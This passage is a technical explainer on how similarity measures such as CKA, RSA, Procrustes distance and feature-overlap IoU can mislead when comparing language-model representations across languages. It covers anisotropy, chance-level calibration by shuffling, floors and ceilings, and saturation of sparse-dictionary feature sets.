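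Centring does not remove the other form of anisotropy, in which a few directions have far more variance than the rest. This form badly distorts CKA.

### How CKA goes wrong

Suppose the first coordinate records whether a sentence is a question, with values of 10 and −10, and the second records size, with values of 1 and −1. English and French have the same values on the first coordinate. Their values on the second match for questions but have opposite signs for statements, so a size probe trained on English performs at chance on French. CKA is still $160{,}000/160{,}016$, or 0.9999. The table compares this case with the rotated square.

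| Measure | Rotated square | Size scrambled, large question coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0 | 0.99 |
| Neuron-wise correlation | 0 | 0.5 |
| CCA | 1 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.9999 |
| RSA | 1 | 0.5 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is identical, 2 the maximum) | 0 | 0.02 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=2$ | 1 | 0.5 |

A size probe trained on English fails on French in both columns. Neuron-wise correlation is the only measure well below 1 in both, but you can't tell from its value of 0.5 in the second column which of the two coordinates failed to carry over.

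Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness when they tested similarity measures on BERT, an early language model. They deleted principal components (the independent directions of variation) from its last-layer activations, starting with the smallest, and compared the result with the original after each deletion. They called a difference detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. CKA crossed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, by which time the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance crossed it at about 85%, with probe accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA, a weighted form of CCA, crossed it at about 55%, with probe accuracy at 75%.

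Suppose two representations vary along the same directions but by different amounts, $\lambda_i$ in one and $\mu_i$ in the other. Procrustes distance reduces to $\sum_i(\lambda_i-\mu_i)^2$, while CKA depends on $\sum_i\lambda_i^2\mu_i^2$. A direction with ten times the spread in both representations therefore gets ten thousand times the weight in CKA, so CKA can miss differences in minor directions. CCA gives all directions the same weight, so it can exaggerate those differences. Training from a new random seed mostly changes the minor directions. When PWCCA was used to compare two BERT models trained from different seeds, their seventh layers were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same model.

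CKA did better when Ding and colleagues used a different task. Across 120 representations that differed in seed and depth, they correlated each measure with differences in the accuracy of a sentiment probe. CKA came first at 0.91, ahead of Procrustes distance at 0.89 and PWCCA at 0.83. When the representations differed in how many principal components had been kept, CKA came last at 0.75, against 0.86 and 0.87 for the other two. So CKA tracks large changes across the whole representation reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to a property stored in a low-variance direction. Nobody knows in advance whether a concept such as smallness or dishonesty is stored that way.

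CKA can also fall when almost nothing has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, consider a set of centred points and a copy of it in which a fraction $\rho$ of the points, at most half, stay where they are while all the others move a distance $c$ in one direction. They prove that

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{\mathbf{x}}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|\mathbf{x}\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

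Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_S$ is the average of the points that stay, $\overline{\|\mathbf{x}\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all the points, and $d$ is the effective number of dimensions over which the variance spreads. If the two "small" corners of the square stay and the two "large" ones move away, the limit is $1\times\frac{1}{2}\times\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. The limit can be far lower with real data. CKA centres the tables, so moving one point away from all the others has the same effect as moving all the others away from it. With 10,000 points, the first factor is then about 0.0001. If the point has average length, the limit is only 0.001 even with 100 effective dimensions.

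They tested this on an image classifier's last-layer activations for 10,000 pictures from ten classes. When they shifted the activations for one class without crossing any boundary between classes, CKA with the original quickly fell to near 0, though one linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations for a single picture could also lower CKA, but they had to move much further. In language data, the shifted class might be all the sentences that contain a number, and the single picture might be one badly formatted line.

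An outlier that appears in both contexts has the reverse effect. If the same sentence lies far from the rest in English and in French, it dominates both $K$ and $L$, and CKA approaches 1 regardless of how the other sentences are arranged. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the high CKA between later layers of large image classifiers to a few dominant pictures. A simple check is to remove the rows with the largest norms and recompute the score.

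The same group then manipulated CKA by continuing to train a classifier that had an accuracy of 85.9%. They added an objective that pushed the CKA between its layers toward chosen values while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.5% when they made all the layers look alike and 85.4% when they made them all look different. They could even make the grid of layer-by-layer scores form a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot. In the network with uniformly similar layers, they found that training had displaced part of a single class, as the theorem would suggest. A network's performance therefore places very little constraint on the CKA between its layers. This doesn't mean that published scores are fake, since nobody trains a language model to produce a particular CKA.

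Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the optimisation in the other direction in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They adjusted synthetic data directly to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains, and checked whether the variables of the monkeys' task became decodable. With CKA and with linear regression, the synthetic data reached high scores while a linear decoder still could not recover those variables. This did not happen with Procrustes distance. The likely reason is again that CKA depends mostly on the few directions with the most variance, so the optimiser can reach most of the score before it matches the other directions. The score at which the task variables become decodable also varies, so no single CKA value counts as good in general.

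A low score can be just as misleading. Suppose the English activations form the original square, and the French activations have the same two coordinates, unrotated, plus a third that takes values of 10 and −10 and is unrelated to size or setting. CKA falls to 0.014, even though every English probe works perfectly in French as long as it ignores the third coordinate.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025) derive the general result in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They wanted to train networks to solve a task in a new way by penalising similarity to a network that had already solved it, and realised that a network could evade the penalty by copying the old solution and adding irrelevant activity. If the two representations share $k$ dimensions, and the added activity is strong and spread over many dimensions, CKA on $n$ inputs is at most about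 $\sqrt{k/n}$. With ten shared dimensions and 1,000 inputs, CKA is therefore at most about 0.1, even though both representations contain the same information about the task.

They state that RSA also vanishes, but their derivation uses an uncentred cosine between squared distances. This gives the mean of the original squared distances divided by their root mean square, and this ratio does not shrink as $n$ grows. The rank correlation defined above does fall toward zero, because the noise determines the order of the distances.

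Their remedy was to measure how well a linear regression predicts one representation from the other in a chosen direction. Predicting the clean representation from the noisy one works perfectly, while the reverse explains only about $k/n$ of the variance. For two languages, running the regression both ways would distinguish a French representation that lacks some of what the English one contains from a French representation that contains all of it and more. However, regression ignores linear maps, so it gives evidence about readability but can't establish a common carrier. It also needs many more inputs than dimensions, for the same reason as CCA.

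### Is there a best measure?

The largest comparison so far is *ReSi*, a benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024). It applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, so each test substitutes something that should vary with it. Two tests check whether a measure tracks differences in behaviour between networks trained from different seeds, one using overall accuracy and the other individual outputs. Three check whether it can distinguish groups of networks trained differently: with correct or random labels, with or without a misleading shortcut in the data, and with more or less variation added to the training examples. The last checks whether the measured similarity between layers falls as the distance between them grows.

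No measure ranked first on language, images and graphs alike. CKA ranked first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbours, which divides the size of their overlap by the size of their union, did best on images. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

Even on language, where CKA ranks first on average, its results vary widely. For BERT models trained to classify film reviews, it had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in output but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. On the test with random labels, where a perfect measure scores 1, CKA scored 0.59, while a measure that rotates one table onto the other and then averages the cosines scored 0.99. Data preparation also affected results on this test. Procrustes distance scored 0.49 when the analysts scaled both tables to unit norm and 0.86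 when they did not, presumably because training on random labels changes the overall size of the activations.

*From Layers to Networks*, by Khandait and Gerken (2026), improves on some of these results by combining layers. Their method converts each layer's matrix of similarities into the transition probabilities of a random walk between inputs. It then multiplies the matrices of several layers, so that two inputs end up close only if a chain of similarities connects them through the layers. Finally, it applies CKA to the product. On the film reviews, the correlation with accuracy differences rose from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT and from 0.48 to 0.58 for SmolLM2, a larger language model. The new measure also scored highest on the hardest test from Ding and colleagues, predicting how well differently seeded models handle antonyms, with a rank correlation of 0.41 against 0.23 for ordinary CKA.

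The combined measure did not do better on every test. For differences in BERT's individual outputs, it scored 0.40 and ordinary CKA scored 0.48, and the results on graphs were mixed. The best choice of layers also depended on the test. Layers spread through the whole network worked best for accuracy, while using only the deepest layers worked best for individual outputs. The original 24 measures used the last hidden layer, so their layers were not chosen to suit each test. A combined score is also less suited to comparing languages, because it would hide the tendency of sharing to peak in the middle layers.

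The choice of measure does not always matter this much. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of brain activity during scene viewing, used both RSA and a bias-corrected CKA. Their scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions, and the main finding was the same. The theorem of Yamins and Nayebi gives a reason to expect agreement. If a linear map relates two networks at two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of every neuron in the first layer, then individual neurons must also match, up to reordering and rescaling. The theorem doesn't rule out a rotation between English and French inside one network, where the inputs differ.

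The *ReSi* tests have the same limitation. They all compare networks or layers, and none tests whether one layer represents a concept along the same direction in two contexts. A high rank in *ReSi* is therefore a reason to trust a measure of overall arrangement, but not to prefer it for showing that two contexts share a direction. Someone claiming that English and French share a direction for smallness should start with a measure that responds to rotation, such as the cosine between the English and French difference vectors, averaged over many items.

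Procrustes distance can then help to explain a low score. The researcher computes it twice on the same centred and scaled tables, once with the best rotation and once without rotation. For the rotated square, the distance is 0 with rotation and 2 without, so the languages have the same arrangement in different directions. If both distances are large, either the arrangements differ as well or one language has a lot of variance that the other lacks. A regression in each direction can help to separate those two cases.

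## Finding what score chance would give

The rotated square scored 1 on CKA, but it contained only four sentences in each language. There are 24 ways to pair four English sentences with four French ones. Eight of them, including the correct one, give a CKA of 1 and the other sixteen give 0.5, so a random pairing scores 0.67 on average. Because a random pairing gets a perfect score a third of the time, the original score is very weak evidence that the two languages have anything in common.

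Every similarity score needs to be compared with its *chance level*, the average score after we shuffle which English sentence goes with which French one. The chance level is well above zero for several popular measures, and it can vary with the number of inputs, the model and the layer.

### Why unrelated activations score above zero

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ contain nothing but noise. Each has $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and every entry is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA is $\|X^\top Y\|_F^2$ divided by $\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F$. Each of the $d^2$ entries of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of $n$ products, with mean 0 and variance $n$, so the numerator is about $d^2n$. The off-diagonal entries of $X^\top X$ behave in the same way and contribute about $d^2n$ to its squared norm. But each of its $d$ diagonal entries is a sum of $n$ squares, which is close to $n$, and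 together these add about $dn^2$. The same is true of $Y^\top Y$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d^2n}{d^2n+dn^2}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

For a layer with 4,096 neurons, pure noise scores about 0.80 with 1,000 sentence pairs and 0.29 with 10,000. It takes about 78,000 pairs to bring the chance score down to 0.05.

The cause is easier to see in $K$ and $L$, the matrices of dot products between sentences. A noise vector's dot product with itself is about $d$, but with another noise vector it is only about $\sqrt{d}$ in size. The diagonal entries of both matrices are therefore much larger than the rest, and they coincide however the analyst pairs the sentences. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes the same problem in methods for checking whether one language model derives from another. Some of those methods treat a high CKA as evidence of common origin, but unrelated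 random representations also score high when there are many dimensions and few inputs.

A trained model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so 4,096 neurons rarely amount to 4,096 dimensions. A common measure of effective dimension is the *participation ratio*,

$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal component. It equals $d$ when $d$ directions have equal variance, and it is close to 1 when a single direction has nearly all of it. Over all possible shuffles, the average CKA is exactly $\sqrt{\gamma_X\gamma_Y}/(n-1)$, with both ratios computed on the same $n$ inputs. If a layer has an effective dimension of 50 in both languages, its chance level for 1,000 pairs is 0.05 instead of 0.80. (In the noise example, 1,000 inputs cannot reveal all 4,096 directions. They give a participation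 ratio of about 804, and the formula again yields 0.80.)

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of vision and language models, also found that the chance level of CKA depends on effective dimension, not the number of neurons. The median difference between predicted chance levels and averages from shuffled data was less than 0.1%. Effective dimension changes from layer to layer, so a rise in raw CKA towards the middle of a model may only reflect a rise in the chance level.

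Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. After a shuffle, a sentence's $k$ French neighbours are a random selection from the $n-1$ other sentences, so each has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being an English neighbour. The expected overlap is therefore $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,000 sentences. It doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, and the analyst can use the same $k$ for every model.

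| Measure | Typical score for shuffled pairs |
|---|---|
| Mean cosine | The average cosine of mismatched pairs, near 1 if activations crowd into a narrow cone |
| Neuron-wise correlation | 0 |
| CCA | A correlation of 1 for every pair of directions it finds, if neurons outnumber inputs |
| CKA | $\sqrt{\gamma_X\gamma_Y}/(n-1)$ |
| RSA | About 0 |
| Procrustes distance | Below its maximum of 2, and lower when there are more dimensions per input |
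| Neighbour overlap | $k/(n-1)$ |

### Reporting the best layer

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer will show the most overlap, so they often compute a score for every layer, or for every pair of layers when comparing two models, and report the highest. But the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If the scores of unrelated representations were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 32 would be about two standard deviations above the mean on average. Comparing every pair of layers in two 32-layer models gives 1,024 scores, and the highest of those would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on average.

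Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is usually smaller. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove an upper limit that holds however strongly the layers depend on each other. If every layer pair has the same chance level $\mu$ and a spread of at most $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is no more than $\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$. In practice the chance level varies between layers, and taking the maximum favours layers with a high chance level.

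Khaous and Wisniewski found that the way layers were chosen reversed a ranking. They tested image models on simple computer-generated pictures, for which the correct arrangement is known exactly. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 0.731 at its best layers, ahead of raw pixels, which have no layers to choose from, at 0.693. When every model had to use the same relative depth, ResNet-50 fell to 0.605, behind the pixels. It also scored 0.605 when its layer was chosen by leave-one-out, so the drop may not be only because a fixed depth suits ResNet-50 badly.

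### Measuring chance by shuffling

Formulas for the chance level depend on the measure and on how the analyst prepared the data. Gröger and colleagues therefore estimate it directly, with a procedure that works for any measure:

1. Compute the score $s$ for the correct pairing.
2. Keep the English table fixed, shuffle the rows of the French table and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times, with $K$ at least 200.
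3. Put $s$ and the $K$ shuffled scores in one list, sorted from lowest to highest. The critical value $\tau$ is the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the rate of false positives that the analyst will accept. With $K=200$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. For a measure with a maximum of 1, compute the *calibrated score*:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

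The calibrated score is 0 for any score up to the top of the chance range and 1 for a perfect match. The shuffled scores also give a *p*-value, $(1 + n)/(K + 1)$, where $n$ is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as $s$. With 200 shuffles, the *p*-value can't go below 1/201, or about 0.005.

If the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffled score must be a maximum too. For each shuffle, the analyst applies the same shuffle to all the French layers, recomputes every layer's score and keeps the highest. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy the resemblance between neighbouring layers and exaggerate the number of independent attempts. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the best result isn't enough either. In simulations with unrelated representations, Gröger and colleagues found that this maximum still rose with the number of layers.

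Suppose the English and French representations at one layer have a raw CKA of 0.85 and $\tau$ is 0.81. The calibrated score is $0.04/0.19$, or 0.21. If another layer has a raw CKA of 0.60 and a $\tau$ of 0.10, its calibrated score is $0.50/0.90$, or 0.56. The second layer has more similarity beyond chance, even though its raw score is lower.

An artificial case shows that a drop as large as the one from 0.85 to 0.21 can be correct. Gröger and colleagues analyse two representations made of a common signal plus separate noise. If the signal accounts for half the variance in each, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the expected raw score is about $(0.25\times1000+4096)/5096$, which is 0.85. Subtracting the chance level of 0.80 and dividing by the remaining 0.20 gives 0.25 again. They also prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed while the number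 of dimensions grows, the raw score approaches 1 whatever the true value. With real activations nobody knows the true value, and a calibrated score of 0.21 can't be read as the percentage that the languages share.

The procedure takes little compute for CKA and neighbour overlap, because a shuffle only reorders similarities already computed. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap. A stricter $\alpha$ lowers the calibrated scores slightly.

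The guarantee on false positives holds only if every pairing would be equally likely when the two tables are unrelated. Groups of related inputs can violate this condition. For example, several sentences from one news article will resemble each other in both languages, and shuffling single sentences breaks up the groups as well as the pairs. The range of chance scores may then be too narrow. For such cases, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, which move whole groups or swap inputs only within a group.

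### Retesting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Chance distorts similarity scores most in comparisons between models of different sizes. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that AI models represent the world increasingly alike as they become more capable, even if some learned from images and others from text. One piece of evidence was that more capable language models scored as more similar to vision models. But more capable language models also tend to be wider and deeper, and both can raise scores by chance.

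Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairs of models. Like Huh and colleagues, they took the best layer pair each time. For each measure, they then correlated the similarity scores with the language models' capability ranking.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
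| Procrustes (fewer models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that there is little evidence of growing similarity in the overall arrangement, but that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours. The linear CKA result alone, a correlation of 0.45, would leave room for a weaker trend in overall arrangement. *From Plato to Aristotle* supports the conclusion about overall arrangement for one family of language models, BLOOMZ. In that family, the trend of CKA with size fell from 0.89 to −0.29 after subtracting the average shuffled score, and to −0.02 with the calibrated score.

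Calibration weakened the claim that similarity grows, but all 204 model pairs still scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Most had the lowest *p*-value that 500 shuffles allow.

The gap between raw and calibrated scores was largest for a variant of CKA that counts only very close points as similar. Its raw scores were near 1, yet most model pairs were indistinguishable from chance. With such a strict cut-off, each input is similar only to itself, so any two representations produce almost the same similarity matrix. Gröger and colleagues take this as a sign that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

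### What debiased CKA leaves uncorrected

Changing the measure can also lower the chance level. *Debiased* CKA sets the diagonals of $K$ and $L$ to zero before comparing them and adjusts the centring to match, so its average over shuffled pairs is about 0. Unlike ordinary (*biased*) CKA, it can be negative.

Murphy and colleagues showed how much debiasing can matter by comparing two image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. Biased CKA was only slightly higher when pictures and scans were correctly paired than when they were shuffled. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled scans and positive for the correct pairing in some brain areas. Only the debiased scores reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. For magnetoencephalography recordings, biased CKA was high, but debiased CKA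 showed no similarity even for the correct pairing.

They recommend two controls, random numbers and shuffled recordings, because they produce different biased CKA scores. Noise matched to the mean and spread of each point in the brain scored like any other noise, but shuffled scans did not. They suggest that biased CKA responds partly to the general structure of brain data. Differences in effective dimension probably explain much of this, since independent noise varies in far more directions than a real scan. For the same reason, a language model's chance level should come from its own shuffled activations rather than random numbers.

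Gröger and colleagues found that debiased and calibrated CKA agree closely for a single pair of representations. But debiasing corrects only the average score for unrelated representations. Individual scores still scatter around zero, so the analyst needs a critical value, and the highest score across many layers remains inflated. This may explain why debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 with capability until Gröger and colleagues also calibrated the choice of layer.

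Debiased CKA can also be too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it corrects for having a limited sample of inputs but not for having a limited sample of neurons. Suppose an experiment records $Q$ of a population's neurons, and the full population has an effective dimension of $\gamma$. Let $r=Q/(Q+\gamma-1)$. When the experiment compares two populations, $a$ and $b$, the expected score is roughly

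$$\sqrt{r_a\,r_b}\;\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}}$$ For two perfectly matching populations with 300 dimensions and 200 recorded neurons each, debiased CKA would be about 0.40 instead of 1. Murphy and colleagues had concluded that debiasing removes the dependence on the number of neurons, because random matrices of any width scored 0. Chun and colleagues reply that this holds only when the true similarity is 0, since the error multiplies the true value.

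They checked this on recordings from monkeys' visual areas by comparing two separate sets of electrodes in the same area of the same animal, which should give a CKA of 1 on average. With few electrodes, the biased and debiased versions were both far too low, while a new estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling came close to 1. Researchers can usually read every neuron in a language model's layer, so this problem arises only if they keep a random subset to save memory.

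### Beating chance with the wrong concept

Shuffling translations breaks the match in names, numbers and topics as well as in meaning (see the section on inputs), so a score above $\tau$ could come from any of them. With enough sentences, even a weak connection will score above $\tau$. CKA can't show which of these produced the score, because a global similarity score does not identify which features two representations have in common (*Unraveling Syntax*, 2025).

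To test for smallness in particular, the analyst needs a shuffle that breaks only the link with size. The four-sentence items described earlier allow this. Each item's score $D$ is positive if the change from large to small moves the activations in a similar direction in both languages. The analyst can toss a coin for each item and, on heads, swap the French "small" and "large" sentences. The swap reverses the sign of that item's $D$, but the sentences still match in topic. If the average $D$ for the correct pairing is higher than 95% of the averages after random swaps, the topic of the sentences can't be the reason. Five items allow only 32 combinations of swaps, so a few dozen items are better.

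Even the swap test can give a positive result for unrelated directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two such directions are rarely exactly perpendicular, and their cosine is typically around 0.016 or −0.016. If it is positive and the items are consistent, the test may detect it. It therefore helps to compare mismatched concepts as well, such as the English change from large to small with the French changes from hot to cold and from new to old. If the matching pair doesn't score clearly higher than the mismatched pairs, the overlap isn't specific to size.

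### Floors and ceilings

Shuffling also can't show whether the similarity comes from training. A network with random weights tends to produce similar activations for similar inputs, so it can beat a shuffled baseline without having learned anything.

The vowel study shows most clearly how much this matters. Its measure, RSA, has a chance level of about 0 when the vowels are shuffled. The table repeats the three median scores given earlier and adds the other controls that Khaous and Wisniewski used.

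| Representation | Agreement with the acoustic map |
|---|---|
| Vision model that had never processed sound | 0.33 |
| Speech networks with random weights | 0.50 |
| Neural audio compression | 0.84 |
| Plain spectral features | 0.85 |
| Pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| The acoustic map compared with itself | 0.99997 |

The vision model received the recordings as pictures of their frequencies over time. Its score of 0.33 shows what a trained network of a similar type can recover with no experience of sound. The random-weight networks show what a speech model's architecture achieves before any training. They are the better floor because they differ from the trained models only in training. Pre-trained models cover 80% of the distance from 0.50 to 1, and plain spectral features cover 71%. Without the lower rows, a reader might credit the whole 0.90 to pre-training.

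The floor depends on the measure. The same random-weight networks scored 0.50 with RSA, 0.67 with CKA and 0.83 with a similarity score based on Procrustes distance. A score of 0.80 is therefore well above the floor for RSA but below it for Procrustes. The advantage of pre-training over spectral features is about four times as large with RSA (0.047) as with Procrustes (0.012) in raw score. As a share of the distance from floor to ceiling, the advantages are closer, at 9.4% with RSA and 6.7% with Procrustes.

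For English and French, the equivalent control is the same language model with random weights, run on the same translations. Any similarity it shows comes from the architecture and the text, for example from tokens that two sentences share. But random weights do not always give a lower score than trained ones. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared a trained pair of models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, with an untrained pair. In the middle layers, the untrained pair was more similar by CKA and Procrustes, while neighbour overlap was three to six times higher for the trained pair. Trained and untrained networks can have different effective dimensions, so it is safer to calibrate each against its own shuffles before comparing them.

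Even two measurements of the same thing often cannot reach a score of 1. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study of how training text shapes a model's representations, trained five copies of a small language model on each of five collections of text, changing only the random seed within each collection. CKA between copies trained on the same text shows how reproducible a representation is, and therefore the most similarity one could expect between models trained on different text.

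A realistic ceiling can change how we interpret a low score. Chun and colleagues used their corrected estimator to compare the same visual areas in two monkeys. CKA between the monkeys was about 0.6 in V1 (an early area), 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT (a late area). Image-recognition networks were also less similar to IT than to V1, but their scores fell by a similar factor, so relative to the ceiling set by the monkeys' similarity to each other, the networks matched all three areas about equally well.

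For a language model, one could compare English sentences with their English paraphrases. If that comparison gives 0.75, a score of 0.70 between English and French is close to the highest one could expect.

When paraphrases or repeated recordings aren't available, the analyst can split the data in half and compare the halves. Khaous and Wisniewski did this for their acoustic map and found a median reliability of 0.997. Spanish reached exactly 1, which was not hard because its five vowels give only ten distances to rank. They also warn that a reliable measurement can still be wrong, because software that consistently mismeasures a vowel's resonances will make the same error in both halves.

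## Counting the features that two contexts have in common

The measures so far compare whole activations. A sparse dictionary seems to offer a more direct comparison. A researcher can list the features active on an English text and those active on its French translation, then count how many appear on both lists. The resulting percentage depends on which features the researcher lists, how long the texts are and what the count is divided by.

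### Anthropic's procedure

To find out whether the antonym example was typical of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues compared whole paragraphs with their translations, in four steps:

1. Take paragraphs on a wide range of topics and have Claude translate each one into French and Chinese.
2. Run every version through the model and record each feature that is active on at least one token.
3. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, divide the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This is intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity.
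4. Compute the same score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, as a baseline.

Pooling features over the whole paragraph avoids the need to match each word with its translation. But the count does not record where, how often or how strongly each feature is active. For example, a smallness feature counts as shared if it is active on "small" in the first English sentence and on "minuscule" in the last French one.

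Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. This fits the idea that early layers assemble tokens into words and concepts, and late layers turn concepts back into the tokens of one language. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Shared tokens can't easily explain the increase for those pairs, because Chinese shares few tokens with English or French.

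Anthropic states in its public summary that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features that a smaller model does. That proportion is this IoU, not a fraction of the 30 million features in the dictionary. Anthropic also presents the result as evidence that shared circuitry grows with scale, but this experiment recorded only which features were active, not how they affect each other.

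Comparing two models also involves two dictionaries, since each model needs its own. Dictionaries that differ in size or sparsity have different levels of chance overlap, so the comparison should account for each model's baseline. In a hypothetical case where unrelated paragraphs scored 0.10 in both models and translations scored 0.20 in one and 0.40 in the other, the second model's raw IoU for translations would be twice the first's, but its excess over the baseline would be three times as large.

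### What to divide by

Suppose an English text and its French translation each activate 100 features, and 60 of these are the same. One researcher divides by the size of either set and reports 60%. Another divides by the 140 features active in at least one language and reports an IoU of 0.43. When the sets are the same size and $c$ is the fraction of each set that is shared, the two figures are related by

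$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{c}{2-c}$$

The choice between IoU and the fraction $c$ also affects comparisons between models. If IoU doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, $c$ rises from 0.33 to 0.57, a factor of only 1.7. A claim of "more than twice the proportion" can therefore be true for IoU but false for $c$.

When two sets differ in size, their IoU can be low even if they share most of the smaller set. Suppose the English text activates 50 features, the French text activates 200, and 45 are in both. The shared features make up 90% of the English set but only 22.5% of the French set, and the IoU is 0.22. Even if the French text activated all 50 of the English features, the IoU would be only 0.25. A language that needs more tokens for the same sentence tends to activate more features, which lowers the highest possible IoU.

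### How long texts fill the sets

Two lists of features can overlap by accident. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, derived the expected amount for ecologists who compare which islands two bird species occupy. Here the two texts take the place of the species and the features take the place of the islands. If one text activates each feature with probability $p_1$, the other does so with probability $p_2$, and all of this happens independently, then

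$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IoU}]=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1+p_2-p_1p_2}$$

When each set contains every feature that fires anywhere in a text, a feature's probability of being in the set depends on the text's length. A feature that fires on each token independently with probability 0.5% fires at least once in $L$ tokens with probability $1-0.995^L$.

| Tokens in each text | Chance that a given feature is active | Expected IoU of unrelated texts |
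|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Two unrelated texts of 200 tokens would therefore have a higher IoU than the 0.43 in the earlier example, and at 1,000 tokens almost every feature would be in both sets. This effect is called *saturation*.

A rate of 0.5% is high for a large dictionary. One that keeps 32 of 131,072 features on each token has an average rate of 0.024%, and the formula then gives an expected IoU of only 0.02 for 200-token texts. But the formula treats all features as equally likely to be active, and real features differ greatly in frequency. If the average rate is still 0.5%, but a tenth of the features are each active on 5% of tokens and the rest are never active, the expected IoU for unrelated 20-token texts is 0.47 instead of 0.05.

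Measurements confirm that the formula's estimate can be far too low. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, counting only the features active on each sentence's last token. At a middle layer of the model Gemma-3-27B, about 22 of 16,384 features were active on average. Two random sets of that size have an expected IoU below 0.001. Yet English sentences and unrelated Russian ones had an IoU of 0.13, averaged over all layers. Most of the sentences probably ended in a full stop, which would activate end-of-sentence features whatever the topic.

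English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average IoU of 0.39, with a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Two sets of 22 features share about five features at an IoU of 0.13, the score for unrelated sentences, and about twelve or thirteen at 0.39. Two differently worded English versions of the same sentence scored only 0.63. If that is the realistic ceiling, the Russian paraphrases are about halfway between unrelated sentences and it.

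Karne also tried counting a feature as active if it fired on any token in the sentence, as Lindsey and colleagues did. The IoU rose to nearly 1 and no longer separated translations from unrelated sentences. Sentence length alone can't explain this, because the sentences averaged 26 to 45 tokens across languages, and at about 22 features per token, even 45 tokens would activate at most about 1,000 of the 16,384 features. One possible cause is that a token found in every text, such as the start-of-text marker, activates a large part of the dictionary. Anyone who pools over tokens should check for such a token and exclude it. The feature sets in Lindsey and colleagues' experiment can't have been this full, because their scores still differed between layers and models.

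Chung and colleagues also provide a significance test, but almost any real overlap would pass it. With 16,384 features and the 20-token row of the table, 95% of scores arising by chance would lie between about 0.043 and 0.057. Two unrelated texts that share only punctuation features could easily exceed that range. Unrelated texts of the same length, in the same two languages, make a better baseline because they also contain common features such as punctuation.

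### Why overlap rises with length

Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee of Anthropic, who reported in September 2025 that IoU rises with the length of the text, considered two explanations.

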